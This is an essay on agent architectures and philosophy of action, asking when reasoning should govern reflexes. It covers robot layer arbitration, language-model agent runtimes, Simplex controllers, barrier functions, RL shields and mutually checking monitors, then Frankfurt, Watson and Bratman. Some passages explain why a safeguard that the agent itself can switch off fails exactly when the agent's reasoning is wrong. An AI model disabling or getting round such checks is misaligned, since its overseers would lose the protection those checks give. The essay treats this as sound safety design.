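| The reflex always has priority | Never crosses | Backs away |
| A control rule hides the sensor reading or blocks the reflex's command | Crosses | Falls |
| The commands add up, forward 1.0 and back 0.8 | Creeps across | Creeps into the hole |
| The commands add up, 1.0 each | Stalls | Stalls at the edge |
| Weighted voting, equal weights | Takes a detour | Takes a detour |
| The planner relaxes the threshold on the grating only | Crosses | Backs away, if the sensor can tell a hole from the grating |

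*Reactive and Hybrid Architectures*, a set of lecture slides, notes that designers often rank the reactive part of an agent above the deliberative part. The drawback of fixing this priority is that the map can never correct the sensor at the grating, however reliable the map is.

The control rules in the table come from TouringMachines, an architecture that Innes Ferguson designed for simulated vehicles. It has a reactive layer, a planning layer and a modelling layer, which builds models of other agents and of the agent itself. One reactive rule printed in the slides turns the vehicle by a fixed angle if it is moving and the kerb ahead is closer than a threshold. All three layers receive sensor readings and can issue commands, and each works as if it alone controlled the vehicle, so conflicts are inevitable.

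Ferguson resolves them with rules that run at fixed points in every cycle. At the start, censors remove selected readings before they reach a layer. In the slides' example, a censor deletes the record of one obstacle from the reactive layer's input, so that layer can't respond to it. At the end of the cycle, suppressors delete selected commands before they reach the wheels. One of them stops the reactive layer from steering away from a lane marking when the agent intends to overtake the vehicle in front. Overtaking involves crossing the marking, so without the suppressor the reflex would spoil the manoeuvre.

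A suppressor overrides the reflex, whereas a censor leaves it intact and keeps the trigger from reaching it. The suppressor for overtaking also depends on what the agent currently intends, so the agent's planning helps govern its reflexes here, even though Ferguson wrote the rules. A censor could delete the robot's cliff reading wherever the map marks a grating. The robot would then cross gratings without trouble, but if one were missing, the censor would still delete the reading that could have kept the robot from falling.

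Ronald Arkin's robots have no such rules. Each of their behaviours, which he calls motor schemas, produces an arrow with a direction and a strength, and the robot follows the sum of the arrows. In *Planning to Behave*, Arkin and MacKenzie argue for combining reactive control of this general kind with knowledge about the world. Adding arrows works well for obstacles to one side, since a pull forward and a push to the left add up to a curve around the obstacle. At the grating, the arrows point in opposite directions. If the planner pulls forward with a strength of 1.0 and the reflex pushes back with 0.8, the robot moves forward at 0.2. At the Create 3's normal top speed, that is about 6 centimetres per second, which matches neither subsystem's output. The robot would cross a safe grating too slowly and would still drive into a hole.

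Voting selects one command instead of mixing several. In Julio Rosenblatt's DAMN, an architecture for mobile robots, each behaviour gives every available command a vote between −1 and +1. An arbiter multiplies each vote by its behaviour's weight, adds up the votes for each command, and picks the command with the highest total. Suppose the planner gives +1 to going forward, −1 to reversing and +0.5 to a detour, while the cliff reflex gives −1, +1 and +0.6. With equal weights, forward and reverse both come to 0 and the detour wins with 1.1. If the planner's votes count four times as much, forward wins with 3 against 2.6 for the detour. If the reflex's votes count four times as much, reversing wins with 3 against 2.9 for the detour. Voting can find a compromise that adding arrows can't, but only because the behaviours also vote on their second choices. The outcome also depends heavily on the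 weights someone has chosen.

The remaining rule puts the view into practice most directly. Suppose an ordinary floor returns 100 units of light, the grating 15 and an open hole 1, and the reflex fires below 40. The planner lowers the threshold to 8 when the robot reaches the grating and restores it to 40 on the far side. The grating no longer triggers the reflex, but a hole still does. The planner uses the map to predict the sensor's reading, and the sensor can still show that the map is wrong. No other rule in the table both lets the robot cross the grating and protects it from the hole.

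This depends on the sensor registering a difference between a grating and a hole, which it may not do if the grating is very open. It also requires the robot's estimate of its position to be correct, because a threshold meant for the grating could be dangerous if the robot is half a metre away, beside a dark staircase.

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested the wider question of whether behaviours should all compete at once or follow an order. In a simulated environment with many conflicting goals, a reactive system with a hierarchy did better than fully parallel ones. The result supports structure, but the winning system was itself reactive, so it doesn't show that a planner should be in charge of the hierarchy.

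### Where the layers meet

Critics of layered designs mostly accept that robots need both fast and slow processes, but they object to how these designs connect the two. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp, who favoured the three-layer design, listed several problems it had not solved.

One difficulty is timing. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp cited the psychologist Allen Newell, who sorted human activity by duration, with biological processes at 1 to 10 milliseconds, cognitive ones at 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds, and reasoning at minutes to hours. A reflex that runs a hundred times a second completes 6,000 cycles while a planner thinks for a minute, so the planner's settings may be out of date by the time they arrive. The middle layer is supposed to keep the two in step, but they wrote that nobody yet understood how this worked. They also noted that most architectures did not guarantee meeting a deadline, and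 that the controllers ran as fast as they could while their builders hoped this would be enough.

The layers also represent the world differently. A cliff reflex needs only the current light reading, while a planner needs objects with names and positions, such as a grating in a particular corridor. The system has to convert the reading into a fact about the grating, and a decision about the grating back into a threshold for the reflex. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp found no principled method for turning the bottom layer's immediate readings into symbols for the top one, so each team had to devise its own.

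Another complaint is that designers often leave it unclear which layer is in charge. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, writes that such hybrids usually fail because of poor coordination, such as unclear authority or missing criteria for handing over control, and seldom because of a fault in one layer alone. This is a general judgement, not a count of cases. But ATLANTIS and 3T do show that the question of authority is open. In 3T the planner sends plans to the sequencer to execute, whereas in ATLANTIS the sequencer decides when to consult the planner. Gat thinks the two approaches can be combined, and a spacecraft project of his did this by having the sequencer request a complete plan and then execute it.

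Defenders have partial answers. In 3T every routine has declared inputs and outputs and standard procedures for switching it on and off, so the sequencer can handle a new robot's routines in the same way as an old one's. When Gat replaced the rover's task planner with a different kind, the rest of the system worked without changes. CIRCA, an architecture that Hexmoor and Kortenkamp mention as an exception on deadlines, reasons about how long its own reactions take and builds plans with guaranteed execution times. As for authority, Nowaczyk recommends specifying what information the fast layer needs, what it guarantees in return, when it should call on the slow layer, and how long the slow layer may take.

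These measures simplify the connection between the layers, but someone still has to decide that "grating" in the top layer should become "threshold 8" in the bottom one. A planner can make that decision only if someone has given it a model of the sensor.

### Robots that learn both levels

Some recent humanoid robots have the same division between slow and fast, but training produces the connection between the two levels. Figure, an American robotics company, presented a system called Helix in February 2025. Its slow level is a neural network with 7 billion adjustable parameters that processes camera images and spoken or written instructions, updating 7 to 9 times a second. Its fast level is a much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, that controls the upper body 200 times a second. The slow network sends the fast one a list of numbers, which the fast network uses until a new list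 arrives. The fast network therefore makes about 25 motor updates for each update from the slow one.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar structure. One network interprets images and language, running 10 times a second, and another generates movements at 120 times a second. NVIDIA kept this division in N1.5 and N1.6. In January 2026, Figure presented Helix 02, which adds a third network beneath the other two. It runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and whole-body coordination. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and it replaced a large amount of hand-written control code.

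The fast level of these robots is learned, so it is closer to a skilled habit than to a hard-wired reflex. Its success is therefore not direct evidence that reasoning can govern a mechanism fixed by genes or by a designer. The slow level works out what a person has asked for and what is in front of the cameras, but it doesn't reason about the robot's goals.

Even so, the robots are relevant to the objection about representation. The developers train the two networks together, so the numbers that pass between them come to mean whatever makes the movements succeed, and no engineer has to write the translation by hand. However, the numbers no longer have an agreed meaning. An engineer can check that a target of 0.3 metres is sensible and limit its range, but doing the same with a list of learned numbers is much harder.

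### Brains and language-model agents

Brains seem to work more like the layered robots than like a single central planner. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) reviews how layers of control built up during evolution. Newer circuits mostly came to bias and coordinate older ones that already worked, and rarely replaced them. Fast loops in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture and breathing, higher loops select among competing actions, and the cortex supplies predictions that shift the balance between them. A spinal circuit can control its muscles without information about where the animal is going or why.

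The paper contrasts this with agents built around a large language model, a program trained mainly to predict text. The model writes a description of an action, and ordinary software around it, called the runtime, carries it out. The runtime also determines which tools the model may use, when the agent must stop, what it does after an error and what it remembers. The paper calls the boundary between model and runtime the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' separation of mind and body. The model receives information about the runtime's rules only if the runtime writes it into the model's input. In a brain, by contrast, the circuits that make decisions have continuous access to signals about the body's state and errors in movement.

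Language-model agents partly reverse the arrangement found in three-layer robots. In an ATLANTIS robot, the slow layer's advice helps to determine which fast routines run. In a language-model agent, the fixed software determines how the reasoning part can act, and the reasoning part may be unable to adjust that software. The paper describes this as a trade-off. A strong boundary lets developers inspect and restrict what the agent does, but small changes in input format can alter its behaviour considerably, and a narrow channel of text carries less information than the dense connections of a brain.

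The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments of its own, so its claims about which design is more robust remain predictions. It also predicts that the boundary will weaken. As models train on the results of their actions, they learn when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from a mistake. The rules for these decisions then move from the runtime, where a programmer can read and edit them, into the model's parameters.

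## The view that reflexes should have the last word

If a planner can lower the cliff sensor's threshold on a grating, it can also lower it beside a dark staircase when its estimate of the robot's position is off by half a metre. Some theorists and engineers therefore hold that reasoning shouldn't have this power over every reflex. Where a mistake would be fatal, they want a fast, simple mechanism that can stop the agent regardless of what its planner has concluded.

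Defenders of this view have two arguments, which support different conclusions. The first is that an agent with several goals and little time needs something that can interrupt its reasoning. This supports letting reflexes interrupt, but the agent may still overrule them once it has attended to them. The second is that if reasoning can switch off a check, the check fails exactly when the reasoning is wrong. If that is correct, some reflexes should override reasoning as well as interrupt it.

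### Simon's interrupts

The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1963 that computer programs pursued one goal at a time, whereas human thinking serves many motives and never quite separates from feelings. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, tried to show how a program-like mind could have feelings and many motives. He assumed that the brain does only a few things at once, under a hierarchy of goals. In his example, a program for walking to the 1400 block calls one program for walking a block and another for crossing an intersection. The block-walking program calls a program for each step, so every step serves the goal of reaching the 1400 block.

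Such a system can handle several goals by queuing them, if the goals take up little of the available time and arise early enough. Hunger, for example, has to start well before starvation, allowing for how much food the body stores and how long it usually takes to find more.

An agent can't finish its current task before dealing with a flying stone, so Simon added an interrupt system. Some processing must run almost continuously to notice urgent conditions, and it must be able to set the current program aside, either for later or for good. The triggers he listed were events such as loud noises, bodily needs such as thirst, and memories that arouse anxiety. He thought much of what people call emotional behaviour comes from this system. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place him in a line of theorists, starting with John Dewey, who connected emotion with interruptions and conflicts among goals.

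Simon's interrupts don't have the last word. They replace one set of goals with another, which may lead to a long, purposeful sequence of actions, such as a trained soldier's response to the sound of approaching aircraft. An agent with a strong enough goal can also resist interruption. Simon predicted that a hungrier rat would be less sensitive to interruption and so would learn less about where in a maze it gets a shock.

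Simon also described how an intense, persistent stimulus keeps interrupting the response it triggers, so that the animal never completes an organised action. The robot that keeps reversing at the grating is in a similar position. He expected learning to help in most cases. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, whereas a skilled cyclist has combined talking and balancing in one program and seldom needs interrupting. But if an interrupt fails to prevent harm, the next response may be hastier and worse.

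### Alarms in Sloman's architecture

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) presents CogAff (short for "cognition and affect"), a scheme for describing many possible minds, and H-CogAff, his proposal for the human mind. He acknowledges a large debt to Simon's paper.

H-CogAff has a reactive layer and a deliberative layer, which resemble the controller and the deliberator in Gat's robots. Its third layer, meta-management, sits above these and has no counterpart in those robots. Each layer has its own forms of perception and action, so CogAff is a grid of nine boxes. The deliberative layer, for instance, can use the perception that a bridge is rickety. Sloman thinks that many insects have only the reactive layer and that few animals have all three.

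He grants that reactive mechanisms could in principle produce everything the higher layers do. But they would have to store a response to every circumstance in advance, and he suspects that a brain large enough for this would not fit into the physical universe. Deliberation avoids the need to store all these responses, but it is slow and has limited capacity, so it needs protection from trivial interruptions and a way to let urgent ones in.

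An attention filter protects the agent's reasoning from interruption. Its threshold is variable and can rise when the agent is busy with something urgent and intricate. An alarm mechanism receives signals from all over the architecture and can redirect all of it at once, making the animal freeze or flee. It can also have milder effects, such as slowing the animal down or starting a more thorough analysis of its options. Sloman calls the mechanism "stupid" because it relies on fast pattern matching, but he adds that training can reduce both its false alarms and its misses.

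According to Sloman, meta-management can control which alarms get through by varying the filter's threshold. People can learn not to react to something that used to frighten them, and to limit the harm a fright does while they are driving a dangerous machine. So although an alarm can override whatever the higher layers are doing now, those layers can adjust the conditions under which it will do so next time. Sloman writes that all the layers and alarms run concurrently and that none is in total control.

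A 1990s program shows why this arrangement might worry someone who wants a reliable safeguard. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long tested a filter of this kind on a simulated warehouse agent. (This is the computer scientist Timothy Norman, not Donald Norman of the supervisory system.) Their alarms attach an intensity to each goal. If an order is due at five o'clock and takes an hour to prepare, the intensity rises to its maximum at four, the latest the agent can start in time. Signs of danger also raise the intensity temporarily. The agent considers a goal only when its intensity reaches a threshold, and the threshold rises with the agent's workload.

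In one example of the maximum, a hero named Dudley is hungry at lunchtime while Nell lies tied to a railway track. His alarms for hunger and for Nell's danger are both near their peaks, but the peak for Nell's danger is higher, so he has a good reason to skip lunch. If the threshold is high enough, however, an agent ignores even an alarm at its peak, and Dudley would leave Nell on the track if he were busy enough.

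Sloman writes that stupid subsystems would not need to override more intelligent ones if the intelligent ones were faster and had more complete information, so he isn't claiming that alarms judge better than reasoning. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) also rejects the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument that intelligence requires emotions, which rested on patients whose frontal-lobe damage had impaired both. Sloman replies that two abilities can depend on a shared mechanism without either depending on the other. In his view, an intelligent agent with limited resources needs mechanisms that can interrupt it, and disruptive emotional states are a side effect of those mechanisms. This argument for interrupts therefore gets weaker as the agent's reasoning gets faster.

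### When the filter fails

Some interruptions continue after the agent has decided against them. In *Mental Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) use "perturbance" for a state in which motives or alarms distract deliberation or otherwise influence it, and reflective processes have difficulty suppressing them.

In their account, a quick rule of thumb gives each new motive a degree of insistence, which roughly reflects its importance and urgency. The motive reaches deliberation only if its insistence exceeds the filter's threshold. A hungry robot that passes a rare source of energy would normally consider stopping, but if it is under attack, the threshold may be so high that the motive never reaches deliberation. The rule of thumb has to work without deliberation, because its purpose is to reduce how much the agent has to deliberate. It can therefore keep giving high insistence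 to a motive that the agent has already considered and rejected.

Beaudoin and his colleagues use grief as one of their main examples of perturbance. The mourner's attachment keeps producing memories and motives about the person who died, and these overwhelm a limited capacity for thought. Early romantic love has a similar hold on attention. An earworm is a more extreme case, since a tune can be very insistent without being important or urgent. They compare perturbance to thrashing, which happens when a computer has too many tasks for its resources. They don't think perturbance has a function of its own, just as computers aren't designed to thrash.

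Perturbance makes it plausible that reflective control over attention has limits, but it is a poor reason to want them. A person who cannot get a tune out of their head is no safer for it. Perturbance also concerns attention more than movement. Beaudoin and colleagues distinguish a motive's insistence from its intensity, its tendency to drive behaviour, so a person can be unable to stop thinking about a former lover and still not telephone them. To justify giving reflexes the last word, one has to show that they prevent serious mistakes the reasoner would otherwise make.

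### A check that the planner cannot switch off

Suppose a robot's planner mistakes one drop in 100 for safe floor, its cliff sensor misses one drop in 100, and the two errors are independent. If the reflex always has priority, the robot falls only when both fail, which is once in 10,000 drops. If the planner can switch the reflex off wherever it judges the floor to be safe, it will do so at every drop it misjudges, and the robot will fall once in 100 drops, as if it had no sensor.

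The benefit depends on the reflex and the planner getting their information independently. If both relied on the same faulty sensor, one fault would mislead both, and giving the reflex priority would help much less.

Engineers have turned this idea into a standard design called the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) summarises the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a faster program may be too complex to prove correct. The system runs the fast program first, allows it to rearrange the items but not to add, change or delete any, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person does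 the first sort.

A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right command. Sha's solution is to predict the state that the command would lead to and check whether the simple controller could still recover from there. The system allows even an odd command if recovery would be possible, and rejects any command that might lead to instability.

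Engineers call the set of states from which the simple controller can keep everything safe the recoverable region. For a robot rolling towards a staircase, the simple controller might just brake. At the Create 3's normal top speed of 0.306 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 0.306² / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.094 metres.

If the system checks the robot's state ten times a second, the robot can roll another 3 centimetres between checks. The simple controller must therefore take over when the edge is about 12.4 centimetres away. At 0.460 metres per second, it must take over nearly 26 centimetres from the edge. The robot needs a sensor that measures the distance to the edge, which a light pointing straight down can't do.

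Most machines are too complicated for a formula this short. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses barrier certificates to find the recoverable region. These are mathematical proofs that a system under the simple controller will never cross a boundary if it starts on the safe side. The switching logic then samples the machine's state at each time step.

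Sha lists three conditions for the guarantee. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the architecture's own software, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. He suggests building the simple part directly into a chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. Meta-management in H-CogAff would break the first condition, since it can change how easily an alarm gets through. This makes Sloman's design more flexible, but Sha's guarantee would no longer hold.

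The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers of this kind. The normal one is sophisticated and specific to the aircraft, while the secondary one is based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha's other example is a pump that lets a patient recovering from surgery press a button for more morphine. Engineers cannot verify that a patient in pain won't try to take a lethal dose, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The patient's reasoning governs the pump only within limits that the patient cannot change.

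### Limiting commands instead of replacing them

Simplex transfers control all at once. A control barrier function instead reduces the planner's freedom gradually as danger approaches. An engineer chooses a function h of the system's state x, which is positive where the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A command u is permissible only if

dh/dt ≥ −c h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command, and c is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall any further.

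For many machines, the state changes according to f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the machine would do without a command and g describes the command's effect. The inequality then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + c h(x) ≥ 0

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of h. This condition is linear in u, so a computer can find the permissible command closest to the planner's very quickly.

For the robot at the staircase, let d be the distance to the edge in metres and h = d − 0.1, so that the last 10 centimetres are off limits. Driving forwards at speed u reduces d at that same speed, so the inequality becomes u ≤ c(d − 0.1). With c equal to 1 per second and a planner that keeps commanding 0.306 metres per second, the filter produces these speeds:

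| Distance to the edge | Highest permissible speed | Speed the robot drives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.40 m/s | 0.306 m/s |
| 30 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0 |

The filter starts to slow the robot 40.6 centimetres from the edge and never requires a deceleration above 0.306 metres per second squared, which is within the brakes' limit of 0.5. The planner can still turn or reverse the robot freely, because neither brings it closer to the edge.

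As with the gain of a reflex, the filter fails if the constant c is too large for the length of its steps. If c is 20 per second and a step lasts a tenth of a second, the filter allows a robot 15 centimetres from the edge to drive at full speed for two more steps, which takes it about 1 centimetre into the forbidden strip. In this example, the filter is safe only if c times the step length is no more than 1.

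Shields apply the same principle to programs that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward, but some actions, such as driving down the stairs, are dangerous to try. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. They then automatically construct a reactive system, the shield, that enforces the rule.

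The shield can go before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions at each decision, so a robot facing the stairs might get to choose between left, right and back. A shield placed after the learner monitors the chosen action and corrects it only if it would break the rule. Only the second arrangement is an override, because in the first the learner never chooses the dangerous action. Alshiekh and colleagues also work out the conditions a shield must meet for the learner to keep its usual guarantees of settling on a good strategy. However, a learner that has never fallen may never learn why it should avoid the edge, so it may need the shield permanently, whereas Simon's cyclist needs fewer interruptions with practice.

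### False alarms and excessive caution

If the reflex has the last word, the robot still can't cross the grating, however good its map. Defenders can reply that false alarms are often worth tolerating to prevent a fall. Suppose a needless detour wastes a minute and the damage from a fall takes 1,000 minutes to repair. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of a drop is above 1 in 1,001. A well-adjusted reflex would therefore fire at many surfaces that are almost certainly safe, and nearly all of those alarms would be false.

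That reply works only if a false alarm does little harm. If the grating lies across the only corridor, the robot can't do its job. Stopping isn't always safe, either. A robot that stops on a level crossing to avoid one danger is still in the path of trains, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. So the secondary controller in the 777 has to fly the aircraft, which takes much more than a switch that cuts the engines.

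Excessive caution is harder to notice than a false alarm because nothing dramatic happens. Sha recommends that the 777's normal controller keep the aircraft within conditions that the older control laws can handle, so any skill the newer controller has outside those conditions goes unused. His remedy for sorting also applies here. Engineers can replace the simple component once they have verified a better one. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculate, while the system is running, which states it could reach. These calculations can account for the machine's present situation, whereas a boundary fixed in advance has to allow for many situations that may never arise.

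A shield can also keep an agent safe while preventing it from doing anything useful. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger obeys the rule "never fall down the stairs". Engineers use "liveness" for the further requirement that something useful eventually happens. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to repair a shield's rules while preserving liveness.

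Safeguards can also conflict. Suppose the robot is on a narrow landing, with stairs in front of it and a heavy door closing behind it. One barrier function forbids it to move forwards because of the stairs, and another requires it to because of the door. No command satisfies both, so someone has to rank them, which means that arbitration is needed among the reflexes too.

### Who sets the limits

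A guarantee of this kind is a proof about a model of the machine. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, it needs almost 19 centimetres to stop instead of 9.4. A switch at 12.4 centimetres then comes too late, and the robot goes over the edge at about 0.2 metres per second, even though all the software has worked as designed. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge that the original architecture has this weakness, because a physical failure can change how a system behaves, and a simple controller designed for the intact system may then not work. They propose a more robust version that handles software and physical failures together. But a safeguard that adapts to more circumstances is usually more complex, and the original could be verified because it was simple.

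An engineer also used reasoning to choose the 10-centimetre margin, the constant c and the rule against falling, so the reflex's final decision is partly the engineer's. This brings the view close to the idea that reasoning governs reflexes by setting them up in advance. The two views differ over whether the agent itself may change the settings while it is running. Defenders of giving reflexes the last word can accept that the settings came from reasoning, as long as it wasn't the same reasoning whose errors the reflex has to catch. Animals differ because evolution set their limits without reasoning.

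A fixed safeguard can fail too, and an agent that could correct it might also be able to disable it. In *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, Kennedy (2008) points out that a single monitoring layer can't independently check its own operation. Another layer added above it would have the same problem, and so on without end. She instead proposes monitors that check one another.

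Kennedy tested the idea in a simulated world where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges. During a protected training period, the monitors learned the normal patterns of activity in the vehicle's software and in one another. She then introduced faults, some of them in the parts that detect and repair faults. When a component's activity departed from its normal pattern and conditions in the world also worsened unexpectedly, a monitor replaced the component with a trusted backup. An attacker would have to disable every monitor at once to escape detection. The system still relied on the backups being sound and on nobody interfering during training, and the monitors could not check either assumption.

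## The view that a reflective agent makes its reflexes its own

An engineer who lets a reflex override a machine's other controls judges the reflex by whether the machine stays safe. Many philosophers of action have instead asked when a movement such as a reflex counts as something the agent does and when it merely happens to the agent. On the view that grew out of their answers, an agent can govern a response without producing it. For example, a person governs her blinking if she has thought about it, wants it to work roughly as it does, and is ready to intervene when it gets in her way.

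An agent can make a reflex her own without ever changing it, so this is different from setting the reflex up in advance.

### Aristotle's two kinds of rule

Aristotle's *Politics* contains an early version of the idea. The soul rules the body "with a despotical rule", he writes in Benjamin Jowett's translation, whereas the intellect rules the appetites with "a constitutional and royal rule". A despot is a master of slaves, and Aristotle regards a slave as a living instrument. Someone who decides to lift a cup uses her hand as this kind of instrument, because she doesn't have to persuade it first. Constitutional rule is government over free people, who can object. Appetite can also resist, since a hungry person who decides to wait stays hungry. The intellect has to gain appetite's cooperation, largely through upbringing and habit.

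Aristotle draws this contrast while defending slavery and men's rule over women. His defence is worthless, but the difference between commanding an instrument and governing something with its own tendencies doesn't depend on it.

Reflexes fit neither kind of rule very well. The leg is part of the body, but in a knee jerk it moves without orders, and no one can stop it by persuasion. In *Movement of Animals*, Aristotle mentions that the heart and the genitals often move without the intellect's command. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that appetite shares in reason because it can listen to reason, as a child listens to a father, while the part of the soul responsible for nutrition and growth has no share in it. Whether reflection can govern a hard-wired reflex depends largely on whether the reflex is more like hunger or more like digestion, which people can be glad of but hardly rule.

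### Three addicts

The modern discussion starts with Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do things. People also have desires about their desires, some of which Frankfurt calls second-order volitions. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Merely wanting to have a desire isn't enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

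Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. It may be very good at working out how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. The planners in the three-layer robots never reasoned about their own goals, so they would be wantons at best.

Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so when he takes the drug he can truthfully say that a force other than his own has moved him. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it weakened. His will isn't free, because he would act on the craving even if he didn't want to. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it, because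 he has made the craving his own.

None of this requires effort or even much thought. Frankfurt notes that some people are moved by kindness whenever they want to be kind, without forethought or a struggle for self-control. It is enough that what moves them is what they want to be moved by. This makes the theory promising for reflexes, which leave no room for forethought.

A reflex isn't a desire, so the theory has to be extended a little to cover it. A woman learning to put in contact lenses blinks whenever the lens comes near her eye. At the mirror she resembles the unwilling addict, because her eye closes against her will. Later, cycling down a dusty road, she resembles the willing addict, because the same reflex keeps grit out of her eyes and she would hate to lose it. Her newborn son also blinks, but he has no attitude toward the reflex. The reflex works the same way in each case, and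 only the attitude to it varies. The woman wants it to operate on the road and not at the mirror, which is more specific than being for it or against it.

Endorsement alone is too easy to count as governance, though. The side module in Alexander's blue-shooting robot could come to love shooting at blue things, which would make it a willing addict, but it would still have no influence over the laser. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do and differ only in how far the action expresses the self. So endorsement may help determine whether a reflex is the agent's own, but whether she governs it depends on something else.

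### Coasting downhill

Frankfurt supplied a candidate in a later paper, *The Problem of Action* (1978). In an example that Carter recounts, a driver coasting downhill is content with the car's speed and direction, so he may never touch the controls. He is still in control, because he would brake or steer if something went wrong. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference. Such behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it, and it is not enough that some mechanism inside the agent makes the adjustments.

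His example of purposive movement without guidance is a reflex. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, but the person doesn't guide them. Defenders of the view therefore can't claim that people guide all their reflexes, so they have to argue case by case. Breathing is a much better candidate than pupil dilation. The brainstem maintains its rhythm during sleep, yet a swimmer can hold her breath and a singer can control hers. When the singer is thinking about something else, her breathing continues much as the car coasts.

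Readiness to intervene also requires the ability to intervene, not just the right attitude. If someone cut the driver's brake lines overnight, he would coast just as contentedly in the morning and sincerely intend to brake if necessary, but he would not be in control. Even with good brakes, his control is limited. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a second to react and brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, he needs nearly 28 metres to stop. He can stop for a child who steps out 40 metres ahead but not for one who steps out 10 metres ahead, even if he is equally attentive both times. Similarly, if a reflex finishes before its owner can react, her readiness can only affect the next occasion. For example, the woman at the mirror can hold her eyelid open with a finger before she brings up the lens again.

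Di Nucci argues that the guidance account is incompatible with Frankfurt's most famous argument, from 1969. In that thought experiment, a man decides to do something and does it, unaware that someone else would have made him do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci replies that the example works only if action does not consist in guidance. The two views differ on what makes a movement the agent's own. On the 1969 argument, what she actually wanted and did can be enough, whereas the guidance account also requires that she could have changed course.

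An agent can guide its behavior without reflecting on it or endorsing it. Frankfurt thought that a spider guides its own legs when it walks, though not when a boy moves them with strings. Endorsement doesn't guarantee guidance either, since the willing addict can endorse what he does without guiding it. The most defensible version of the view therefore requires both endorsement and guidance. An agent reflectively governs a reflex if she endorses it on reflection and would and could do something about it if she stopped endorsing it.

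### Watson's objection

Frankfurt's theory gives second-order volitions the authority to determine which desires are the agent's own. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked what gives them this authority. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does. But that last want is also a desire, so it seems only to add another competing desire to the conflict. The addict could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. If its authority depends on a still higher-order desire, the same question arises about that desire, with no obvious place to stop.

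Watson also thought that people usually deliberate about which course of action is worth taking, rather than which desires to have. He therefore identified the agent's standpoint with her values, meaning what she judges worth doing when she thinks calmly about how to live. A squash player who has just lost badly may want to hit his opponent with the racket while seeing nothing good in doing so. The urge is foreign to him because it conflicts with his values, regardless of what he thinks about his desires.

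In the mirror example, the objection is that the woman's annoyance at blinking is just another of her tendencies, and a fairly recent one, while the blink has protected her eyes since she was born. It isn't obvious why the annoyance should represent her rather than the blink. If Hume was right that reasoning has to get its goals from outside itself, the annoyance also has no purer origin than the blink.

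Frankfurt had already given one answer in 1971. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. This describes the end of the regress more than it explains why the regress may end there, since people can be decisive for no reason. In 1987 he added a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures, checks it, and gets the same total can stop without being arbitrary, because she has no reason to expect a different total next time. Greenspan discusses wholeheartedness, the notion Frankfurt built on this. By 1992 he explained it as satisfaction, meaning the absence of any inclination to change rather than a further desire.

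Satisfaction stops the regress because it isn't a desire and so doesn't need another desire to endorse it. But Michael Bratman objected that someone might have no inclination to change only because she is exhausted or depressed. If a patient stops minding her tic only because she has stopped caring about anything, she hasn't made the tic her own.

### Plans and policies

Bratman's own answer depends on what plans do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that people need plans because they can't think everything through at the moment of acting. Plans are usually partial. For example, someone might decide today to fly to Boston on Friday and leave the choice of hotel for later. From then on, she rules out options that conflict with the plan and doesn't reconsider it unless something new comes up.

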